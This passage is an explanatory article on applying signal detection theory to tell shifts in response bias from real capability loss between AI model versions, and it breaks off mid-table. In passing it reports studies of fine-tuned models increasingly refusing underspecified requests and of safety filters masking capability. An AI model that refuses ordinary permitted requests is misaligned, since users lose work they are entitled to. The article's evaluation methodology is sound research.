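# Separating response bias from capability change when comparing model versions

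## What a lower score on a yes/no test can mean

The March 2023 release of GPT-4 correctly answered 97.6% of 500 questions asking whether a number is prime, and the June 2023 release correctly answered 2.4%. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes".

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported the two figures in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and many readers took them as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The test list contained only primes, so the scores can't show whether those readers were right. A model would score badly on such a list if it had lost the ability to recognise primes, or if it had never had that ability and had switched its usual guess from "yes" to "no".

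The same ambiguity arises whenever someone compares two versions of an AI model on questions with two possible answers. Customers, researchers and regulators use test scores to judge what retraining did to a model. A lower score may mean that the new version has lost some capability, or that its response bias has changed. Response bias is a leaning towards one answer regardless of which answer is correct. Psychologists had met this problem by the 1960s with human observers, some of whom report a faint signal on the slightest evidence and others only when they are nearly certain. They used signal detection theory to deal with it.

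### The answer table

A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed release of a model. OpenAI offered the March and June releases of GPT-4 side by side through its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and this made a direct comparison possible. A yes/no benchmark is a set of questions, or items, each of which has either "yes" or "no" as its correct answer. A model's answers to it fall into four cells:

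| | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers yes** | hit | false alarm |
| **Model answers no** | miss | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of yes items that the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of no items that it answers yes. Medicine calls the hit rate "sensitivity" and machine learning calls it "recall". Signal detection theory uses "sensitivity" for a different quantity, d′, which measures how well the answers separate yes items from no items. It pairs d′ with the criterion, c, which measures how much evidence the model needs before it answers yes.

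The "yes" can be an action or a refusal as well as a word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies models that must decide when to act. It counts acting when action is called for as a hit, and acting when the model should have held back as a false alarm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats a refusal as the yes, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm.

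Accuracy, the figure that most benchmarks report, mixes the two rates. Suppose a benchmark has N items, and let b be the base rate, the share of items whose correct answer is yes. There are then b × N yes items, of which the model gets a fraction H right, and (1 − b) × N no items, of which it gets a fraction 1 − F right. Adding the correct answers and dividing by N gives

accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

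On a test of 100 items, 60 of which have yes as the correct answer, a model might answer yes to 48 of those 60 and to 10 of the other 40. Its hit rate is 0.80, its false-alarm rate is 0.25, and its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.78.

A model that answers yes to everything has H = 1 and F = 1, so the formula gives an accuracy of b. A model that answers no to everything has H = 0 and F = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − b.

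| Test | Always yes | Always no |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes items | 100% | 0% |
| Half yes, half no | 50% | 50% |
| Only no items | 0% | 100% |

Neither model has any skill, and the choice of test alone moves their scores across the whole scale.

The list of primes belongs in the top row. With b = 1, the second term of the formula vanishes, so accuracy equals the hit rate and the false-alarm rate does not affect the score. One model might answer yes to 97.6% of primes and 2% of composites (whole numbers above 1 that are not prime), while another answers yes to 97.6% of both. Both would score 97.6% on the list, but on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the first would score 97.8% and the second 50%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested composites for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version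 almost always guessed "composite".

### Rival explanations for a drop

A switch in the model's default answer is one of at least five changes that can lower a yes/no score between versions, and a single update can cause several at once.

The simplest explanation is lost knowledge, meaning that retraining has damaged whatever the model relied on to answer the items correctly. This seems to happen. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models further training on mixtures that included legal or medical material, then compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. Training on example instructions and answers lowered scores for knowledge and skills by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models relative to the originals, mostly in mathematics and code, while Qwen models held steady. Default behaviour changed more. Compliance with underspecified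 requests fell by 17.5% in Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma models, which increasingly refused them.

A shift in a model's default answer changes how it responds when it has little to go on, without changing what it knows. Kapoor suggested in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that GPT-4's later training data might have held fewer primes and more composites, which would have shifted its default answer from yes to no when asked whether a number was prime. This was speculation, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to test it.

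A score can also fall because the newer version leaves reasoning steps out of its reply. A language model generates text piece by piece, drawing on what it has already written, so writing out the steps can let it do calculations that it can't do in a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues prompted both versions of GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version typically answered the prime questions with one word. Their test on happy numbers isolates the effect better because they ran it with and without that instruction. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1; the models had to count the happy numbers in a list.) Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With it, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The newer version did slightly better without the instruction, but much worse with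 it, because the instruction improved its score far less.

A lower score can also result from a change in answer format. Many benchmarks use a short program, the parser, to extract the answer from the reply, and a strict parser will mark a correct answer wrong if it arrives in an unexpected form. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% of the time in June, because it capitalized the first letter of the word. In their coding test, the share of programs that passed as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

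A lower score may also reflect a change in the grader. Testers often use a second language model to grade free-text replies, and that model has versions too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator, under a dated model name, to study how an evaluator's preferences shape the agents that adapt to it. The coupling score averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs of the identical protocol in June. The paper attributes the drop to a silent update of GPT-4o, but this is an inference from outside, and a change in the software that serves the model could look the same.

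Changing the scoring rule can shift a score as much as changing the grader. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ran behind safety filters that blocked many science questions. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when an older model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when the testing firm Vals AI counted them as failures.

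### Capability and behaviour

If the score fell because the new version lost knowledge, it can no longer do the task. Under the other explanations, its capability (what it can do with suitable prompting) may be intact, and the lower score reflects its behaviour (what it does on a given prompt) or how testers score that behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor based their criticism on this distinction. They had reason to expect capabilities to hold steady, because chatbots acquire them in pretraining, which takes months for the largest models and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, is cheap and frequent, and can bring out capabilities or suppress them. But Thede and colleagues found that some models did worse at mathematics and code even though nobody had repeated their pretraining, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Some of that loss may still be suppression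 that a better prompt would undo, because benchmark scores measure behaviour.

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance, terms that date from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. For machine learning, *Just aware enough* (2026) uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". Success must also be more than coincidence, which rules out memorised answers and tricks that exploit the test. By this definition, neither GPT-4's 97.6% in March nor its 2.4% in June shows whether it could recognise primes. The March score does not establish the capability because a stock answer that matches the answer key does so by coincidence.

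"Suitable prompting" is the hard part of the definition because nobody can try every prompt, so repeated failures make a lost capability more likely without proving it. Testers can sometimes check the probabilities a model assigns to possible completions instead of relying on its written replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one without the later training that turns it into an assistant, which cannot answer in the format a test requires but may still show the competence in those probabilities. Testers who have only the replies can at least record the prompts, tools and settings they used, because, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) put it in *Frontier Lag*, a capability claim that omits these is really a claim about a testing configuration.

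### Why the difference matters

The distinction between response bias and capability matters most directly for safety claims, because refusing to help with a dangerous task is not the same as being unable to. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, estimated what four models knew about hazardous chemistry and, separately, how often they complied with dangerous requests on the subject. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests and o1 with 10–15%. Compliance alone would suggest that o1 is much safer, which holds only until someone finds a way past its refusals. The researchers treat such results as lower bounds, since better prompting might raise them.

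Safeguards can hide a capability gain between versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards. With safeguards, the two perform comparably, so a tester with access only to the protected versions would have seen almost no change.

Another problem with hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, is that the model name may not identify exactly what researchers tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, audited four models in September 2025 for bias in investment decisions and returned to them a year later. Their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral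 Judgment* (2026) found a similar shift in a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, were supposedly fixed. At a low effort setting, the model produced reasoning on 59% of trials at first and on none later. The paper warns that what changes "may be a policy, not a capability". Published papers seldom include the details readers need to check for such changes. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the papers they could read in full state when the testing took place, and that 21.2% of those on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on.

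The distinction can seem unimportant to people who use the products. If a company has tuned its prompts to one version and they fail on the next, it loses the same working days whether the model has lost the skill or only needs a different prompt. "Your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving," the computer scientist Vishal Misra told Scientific American. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that knowing the capability still exists is little comfort to a frustrated user. A version comparison that reports only "no loss of capability" therefore omits information its readers need.

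The distinction between response bias and lost capability affects the remedy. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief that, combined with other prompt changes, hurt code quality. Users who reached the same models through the API saw no decline. The complaints were justified, and Anthropic could address them by restoring the setting, fixing the bug and deleting the instruction, but those repairs would not have restored a skill that retraining had erased.

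## Measuring skill and default guess separately

Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that this is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, rather than because their eyes are tired. Employers adopted remedies for that reluctance, which would have failed if eyesight had been the problem. Similarly, a new model version's hit rate can fall because the model is worse at telling positive cases from negative ones, or because it is less willing to call a case positive. Signal detection theory separates these two causes using the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and a few assumptions, which need checking.

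### Evidence and a threshold

The theory splits a yes/no answer into two steps. An item gives the observer some amount of evidence for "yes", and the observer answers yes if that amount reaches a threshold, the criterion. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, a psychologist scores a child's behaviour on a checklist and diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at 10 points or more. The score is the evidence, which others can see, and 10 is the criterion. In a memory experiment, the evidence is a feeling of familiarity that only the subject has. For a language model, a natural candidate is how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the next word of its reply.

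If the observer has any skill, yes items produce more evidence on average than no items, but some yes items produce little and some no items produce a lot. The two kinds of item can be drawn as overlapping bell curves along a scale of evidence. The hit rate is the share of the yes curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the no curve above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so an observer can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time only if the curves overlap less.

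In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which disturbed and puzzled colleagues. Part of the reason was that radiologists had different thresholds for calling an image abnormal. They then received instructions to read all images once with a low threshold and re-read the positive ones with a high threshold.

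### The formulas for d′ and c

In the simplest version of the theory, both bell curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let that standard deviation be the unit of measurement, and put zero halfway between the two peaks. The yes curve then has its peak at d′/2, the no curve has its peak at −d′/2, and the threshold sits at c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form to model a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. The two rates follow directly:

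H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Testers observe H and F and want d′ and c, so they need the inverse function, z, which turns a share back into a position on the scale. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.773) = 0.75 and z(0.227) = −0.75. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

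d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Any spreadsheet can do this calculation. A d′ of 0 means that the answers don't separate yes items from no items, and higher values mean better separation. A c of 0 means that the model leans toward neither yes nor no, a positive c means that it leans toward no, and a negative c means that it leans toward yes.

Suppose that two versions of a model take the same test, half of whose items have yes as the correct answer:

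| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.773 | 0.401 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.227 | 0.040 |
| z(H) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 68% |

The later version correctly identifies barely half as many yes items as the earlier one, and its score drops by nine points. (If the share of yes items were different, ordinary accuracy could drop by much more, or rise.) But z(H) and z(F) have both fallen by exactly 1, so the difference between them is unchanged. Under the theory's assumptions, the two versions distinguish yes items from no items equally well, but the later one requires more evidence to answer yes.

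d′ describes answers under a particular prompt, so a lower d′ does not necessarily mean the model has lost capability. c gives the position of the threshold relative to the two curves, so raising the threshold and lowering the evidence for every item can produce the same c. Both d′ and c also depend on the items. Harder items lower d′, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* warns that a criterion estimated from a benchmark's yes/no labels is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples. A model with c = 0.5 on one benchmark and c = 0.2 on another is therefore not necessarily more inclined to say yes on the second. Testing both versions on the same items avoids this problem.

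Older papers often report response bias as β, the height of the yes curve divided by the height of the no curve at the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because β changes when d′ does.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

The formulas give no finite result when a model gets every item of one kind right or wrong, because z(1) is plus infinity and z(0) is minus infinity. This happens easily. If the later version in the example answered only 20 items whose correct answer is "no", it would have a 44% chance of producing no false alarms.

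The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each cell of the answer table:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (yes items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (no items + 1)

With 8 hits on 20 yes items and no false alarms on 20 no items, the corrected hit and false-alarm rates are 0.405 and 0.024, and d′ is 1.74. With one false alarm, the corrected false-alarm rate rises to 0.071 and d′ drops to 1.22. The correction makes d′ computable, but the estimate is still too imprecise to rely on when one answer changes it by about half a unit.

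*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares the log-linear rule with a common alternative that changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. Hautus simulated observers with known d′, 10,000 times for each combination of d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was less biased and always underestimated d′, while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. For example, with a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 under the log-linear rule and 3.12 under the alternative.

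The errors grew as the criterion became more extreme. In one of Hautus's simulations, observers with a true d′ of 1 said yes to 95% of the no items. The alternative rule put their average d′ at 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400, so more items shrink the error. If a new version differs from the old one only in leaning much more strongly towards one answer, the correction may lower its estimated d′ more than the old version's, making the shift in criterion look like a loss of skill. Advocates of the log-linear rule recommend applying it to all the data, whether or not a rate is extreme, so that every version gets the same treatment.

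Unequal numbers of yes and no items can also distort d′. A model that answers yes to everything shows no skill, so its d′ should be 0. On 100 yes items and 100 no items, both corrected rates are 0.995 and d′ is 0. On 500 yes items and 100 no items, the corrected hit rate is 0.999 and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.995, which gives a d′ of 0.51.

### Why balanced accuracy still contains bias

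Balanced accuracy is a popular remedy for response bias because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it, whatever the mix of items. But when a model gives both answers, a shift in its bias can still change its score. In the example, balanced accuracy fell from 77% to 68% with no change in sensitivity.

The shape of the curves explains the fall. At c = 0, the threshold is where the two bell curves cross. Above that point the yes curve is taller, so raising the threshold removes more hits than false alarms. Moving from c = 0 to c = 1 gives the later version 37 fewer hits per 100 yes items and 19 fewer false alarms per 100 no items.

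Balanced accuracy can also hide a loss of sensitivity. A version with d′ = 1.5 and c = 1 scores 68%. If its successor has d′ = 1.0 and c = 0, it scores 69%, even though sensitivity has fallen by a third. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should and not otherwise. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models separated the two kinds of example about equally well but needed opposite corrections to how readily they called the tool.

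The measures rest on different assumptions about what happens when only the criterion moves. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the effect by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every criterion. A measure is free of response bias if it stays constant along the model's actual curve.

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version | Constant along |
|---|---|---|---|
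| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 68% | a straight line parallel to the diagonal |
| H − F (Youden's J) | 0.55 | 0.36 | the same line |
| H / F | 3.4 | 10.0 | a straight line through the origin |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | a symmetrical curve that bows towards the top left |

Youden's J and balanced accuracy share a line because they are the same measure on different scales. J is H − F, and balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(H − F). Their straight line is correct if a model knows the answers to some share of the items and guesses on the rest. Under that assumption, the earlier version knows 55% of the answers and guesses yes half the time on the rest. The later version knows 36% and guesses yes on about 6% of the rest, so its lower score reflects a loss of knowledge. If evidence comes in degrees, the curve for d′ is the better description, and the later version has lost no knowledge. Both accounts fit the four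 rates in the example equally well, so the choice between them must depend on the shape of the ROC curve.

The area under the ROC curve, AUC, avoids this choice when testers have many points on the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen yes item produces more evidence than a randomly chosen no item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With a single point, as from bare yes/no answers, testers must assume the shape of the rest of the curve. If it has the shape that d′ implies, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.856 for both versions in the example. If software instead joins the point to the corners of the plot with straight lines, the area equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.77 for one version and 0.68 for the other.

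Some researchers prefer A′, which estimates the area under the ROC curve from one point without assuming normal distributions. In the example, A′ falls from 0.85 to 0.82, so it reduces the false drop without removing it. Stanislaw and Todorov call such measures controversial.

### False findings about skill in psychology

Whole fields have been misled by choosing the wrong one of these measures. The psychologists Caren Rotello, Evan Heit and Chad Dubé warned in 2015 that a measure whose assumed ROC curve does not match the data makes shifts in criterion look like differences in accuracy, and that more data makes the error worse. A larger sample estimates the wrong quantity more precisely, so the false difference is more likely to pass a significance test and to appear again in replications.

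One of their examples is how people judge logical arguments. Subjects accept a conclusion more readily if they already believe it, whether or not it follows from the premises. The gap between hits and false alarms, H − F, is larger for unbelievable conclusions, and for about thirty years researchers took this to mean that people reason more accurately about claims they doubt. When Dubé, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings, the ROC curves were bowed, and believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. Belief had changed the subjects' willingness to say "valid" without changing how accurately they reasoned.

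The choice of measure has also affected police work. A witness to a crime can view the photographs in a line-up all at once or one at a time. A review of 72 tests with 13,143 participants found a higher ratio of correct to false identifications, H/F, when witnesses saw the photographs one at a time. About a third of American police precincts adopted that method. But H/F rises whenever people become more reluctant to pick anyone. In the table above, it triples without any gain in skill. Later studies that used ROC curves found no advantage for showing the photographs one at a time, and their results suggested that showing them all at once works better.

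The same mistake can happen with AI benchmarks that have thousands of items. On a large enough test, the nine-point fall in the worked example would be highly statistically significant, but it still would not be evidence of lost skill if the model's ROC curve has the shape that d′ implies.

### Building an ROC curve

To find out what shape the curve has, testers need graded answers. They can ask for a rating instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose that the earlier version in the example replies to each item with "certainly no", "probably no", "probably yes" or "certainly yes". Testers can count only "certainly yes" as a yes, or both kinds of yes, or everything except "certainly no". Each choice amounts to a different threshold and yields its own pair of rates:

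| Replies counted as yes | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly yes" | 0.401 | 0.040 |
| Both kinds of yes | 0.773 | 0.227 |
| All except "certainly no" | 0.960 | 0.599 |

The theory predicts these rates for a d′ of 1.5 if the model's three thresholds are at 1, 0 and −1. The top row matches the later version's plain yes/no answers, so the later version behaves just as the earlier one would if it said yes only when certain.

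The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers give a much finer scale. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. For each text, he subtracted the log probability of "human" from that of "AI" and averaged the result over both orders of the two options. Sliding a threshold along this difference traces the whole ROC curve. Laubrock converted the area under the curve (AUC) into sensitivity with d′ = √2 × z(AUC). He computed c at the point where the two answers are equally probable, because a model that always gives its more probable answer switches between them there.

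The graded scale shows differences that the plain answers miss. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Hit and false-alarm rates reveal little in such cases, but the probabilities still rank the texts. This ranking was sometimes backwards. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts, meaning human texts tended to produce more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. Response bias can't explain this, because it shifts the evidence for all texts equally, which doesn't change their order.

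Laubrock also tested whether the theory suits such judgments. If it does, telling a model that 80% of the texts come from an AI, instead of 20%, should change the criterion c but not d′. The criterion changed in 48 of 72 comparisons, and he concludes that the assumption held approximately. Some of the models whose criterion did not change were already giving nearly every text the same answer, so c had little room to move.

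### When one curve is wider than the other

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies as much among yes items as among no items, an assumption Stanislaw and Todorov call "particularly suspect". If it is false, d′ changes with the criterion even when the model separates the items as well as before.

An ROC curve shows whether it holds. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), normal distributions give a straight line, and the slope, s, equals the standard deviation of the no items divided by that of the yes items. A slope of 1 means equal variance, and a slope below 1 means that the evidence from yes items varies more. The measure d_a allows for the difference. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives it as

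d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × intercept

where the intercept is the value of z(H) at which the line crosses z(F) = 0. For any point on the line, the intercept equals z(H) − s × z(F). When s is 1, d_a is the same as d′.

The slope can change the verdict on a version comparison. In the worked example, each version supplied one pair of rates, and the conclusion that sensitivity had not changed relied on a slope of 1. With other slopes, the same rates give different results:

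| Slope of both versions | d_a, earlier version | d_a, later version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.71 |

If the slope is 0.6, the later version has lost a third of its sensitivity, but if the slope is 1.25, it has improved. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate can't show which slope is right. The basic model has two unknowns, d′ and c, and one pair of rates supplies two numbers, so some combination of d′ and c fits any pair perfectly, and the fit is no evidence that the model's assumptions hold. Stanislaw and Todorov also conclude that checking the assumptions takes ratings rather than plain yes/no data.

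### Slopes and temperature in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated such slopes for three small language models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. At low temperatures, a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, while at high temperatures it picks improbable words more often.

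The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84, with the lower values in the two instruction-tuned models. Studies of human recognition memory typically find a slope of about 0.80. If yes/no items had similar slopes, plain d′ would be a poor measure of skill whenever two versions differed much in criterion, and the first two rows of the table above would apply.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, as Cacioli expected, but it also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy. He had predicted in his preregistration that only the criterion would change. On one set of trivia questions, the base model's AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

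In Cacioli's experiment, AUC could rise while accuracy fell because AUC measured how well the model's confidence separated its own right answers from its wrong ones. His questions were open-ended, and his evidence variable, the measure of confidence, was the average log-probability of the words in the answer the model had just written. A "signal" trial was one on which that answer was correct. Higher temperature spread the probabilities out and made the separation clearer, but it also changed the answers and made more of them wrong.

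These results don't describe yes/no items. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* points out that a model answering open questions has no trials without a signal and never makes a yes/no choice, so its ROC curve is about whether its own answers are correct. The criterion in Cacioli's study is likewise a point on each model's confidence scale and doesn't measure a preference for the word "yes". The slopes give good reason to suspect unequal variance in language models generally, but testers who want the slope for a set of yes/no items have to measure it on those items.

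The evidence variable has a weakness even as a measure of confidence. Cacioli found that the log-probabilities of correct answers and the models' own wrong answers hardly differed in most cases (d_a was about 0). When the wrong answers were chosen at random instead, d_a was 1.7 to 3.4. The models did have information about which answers were true, but the fluency of their own mistakes hid it. A manual check also showed that the scoring program missed 30.1% of correct answers, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute values. The paper's printed formula for d_a needs correcting before reuse, because it multiplies z(H) by the slope, s, when the paper's own definition of s requires multiplying z(F) by it.

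The study's comparison of base and instruction-tuned Llama models resembles a version comparison. At a temperature of 1, the two had nearly the same sensitivity on the trivia questions (d_a of 1.45 and 1.39), but their criteria differed by 0.48. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly adjusted how the model responds. The result is suggestive at most, because it comes from one pair of models and relies on the confidence scale just described.

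### When the provider exposes no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, but testers can ask for a confidence rating with each answer and build the ROC curve from the ratings. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models judge AI-written and human-written chat messages under five versions of the prompt. None of them labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, so judging by their answers alone, all four seemed barely able to tell the two kinds apart. Their confidence ratings, however, showed large differences between models. Depending on the prompt, AUC ran from 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. These wide ranges suggest that ratings depend heavily on how the tester asks for them, so both versions in a comparison should get the same wording, and preferably several wordings.

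Testers can also use repeated sampling, asking each question many times at a moderate temperature and using the share of yes answers as the graded evidence. This takes more compute, and it fails on items where the model always gives the same answer. The share also depends on the temperature, so the temperature has to be the same for both versions.

Testers can also try to move the criterion with different instructions and record a pair of rates for each. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* did this for refusals, using eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The paper plots each model's points next to the curve implied by that model's average d′, but cautions that these curves assume equal variance and do not come from sweeping a threshold. The points were also too close together to reveal much about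 the shape of a curve. Averaged over the models, c ranged only from 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing to 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering.

Instructions meant to move the criterion may also change sensitivity. When Cacioli told his models to be conservative, the two instruction-tuned ones refused 8% to 11% of the questions. Their criteria hardly moved, and their sensitivity dropped by 0.11 to 0.25. Points collected this way may therefore come from several ROC curves, and a line drawn through them would have a misleading slope.

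*Sensitivity or Criterion?* gets its graded scale from the questions instead of the model. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state, from −3 to 3. Testers plot the share of yes answers against this score and fit an S-shaped curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score where it crosses one half is the criterion. The method needs only the model's answers and puts every model on the same scale. The curve simplifies the data, though. In the 21 models with the most reliable criteria, the share of yes answers jumped at one point and was flat on either side, so these models responded to whether a tool would do harm and hardly at all to how much it would help.

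Finally, testers can remove the criterion by using a forced-choice test. They show the model a yes item and a no item together, and it has to pick the yes item, for example the prime out of a prime and a composite. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help, because the model has to compare the two items. If it has no preference for the first or second position, its share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve. Both versions in the worked example should pick correctly about 86% of the time. If the later version did clearly worse, the d′ of 1.5 computed from its yes/no answers would be wrong, and a real loss of sensitivity would again be possible.

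## How the share of yes items distorts a version comparison

The two versions in the worked example have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 1.5. Only their criterion differs: it is 0 for the earlier version and 1 for the later, more cautious one. Whether that change looks like progress depends on the base rate of the test:

| Share of yes items | Accuracy, earlier version | Accuracy, later version |
|---|---|---|
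| 10% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 77% | 68% |
| 90% | 77% | 46% |

The earlier version gets 77% of both yes and no items right, so its accuracy is 77% on any mix. The later version gets 40% of yes items and 96% of no items right, so its accuracy falls from 96% towards 40% as the share of yes items rises. A tester would therefore report a 13-point gain with the first set and a large drop with the last. The versions would tie if a third of the items were yes items.

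Real models can switch ranks in the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions with words such as "probably" and "might" follow from their premises. On questions without negation, the very small Qwen3-0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the conclusion followed and 3.0% of the time when it did not, because it nearly always said yes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.2% and 87.0%, respectively. A test with only valid inferences would rank Qwen3-0.6B above Claude Opus 4.7.

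### Which measures depend on the base rate

Testers who distrust accuracy often turn to three other measures. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient, MCC, is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. If q = b × H + (1 − b) × F is the share of items that the model answers yes, then

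precision = b × H / q

F1 = 2 × b × H / (b + q)

MCC = (H − F) × √[b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q))]

For the two versions, these give the following values, with the earlier version first in each cell:

| Measure | 10% yes items | 50% yes items | 90% yes items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.27, 0.53 | 0.77, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.41, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.56 | 0.86, 0.57 |
| MCC | 0.36, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.23 |

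Precision is higher for the later version on every test, because a model that says yes only on strong evidence is usually right when it does. F1 and MCC, like accuracy, are higher for the later version when 10% of the items are yes items, and higher for the earlier version when 50% or 90% are.

MCC changes with the base rate, which may surprise people who chose it to deal with unequal classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) quotes a paper that chose MCC as a "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes". But MCC is the geometric mean of Youden's J and markedness, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) explains. Youden's J does not depend on the base rate. Markedness does, because it is the precision of the yes answers plus the precision of the no answers, minus 1, and both precisions change with the base rate.

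*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reports that half of 22 measures change when only the base rate does. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, lowering the base rate from 50% to 0.1% cut precision from 0.889 to 0.008 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.85 because, as Opitz shows, it is the accuracy a model would have if the test were reweighted to contain equal numbers of yes and no items.

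Holding steady when the base rate changes does not make a measure free of response bias, so testers need to check for both:

| | Not affected by the criterion | Affected by the criterion |
|---|---|---|
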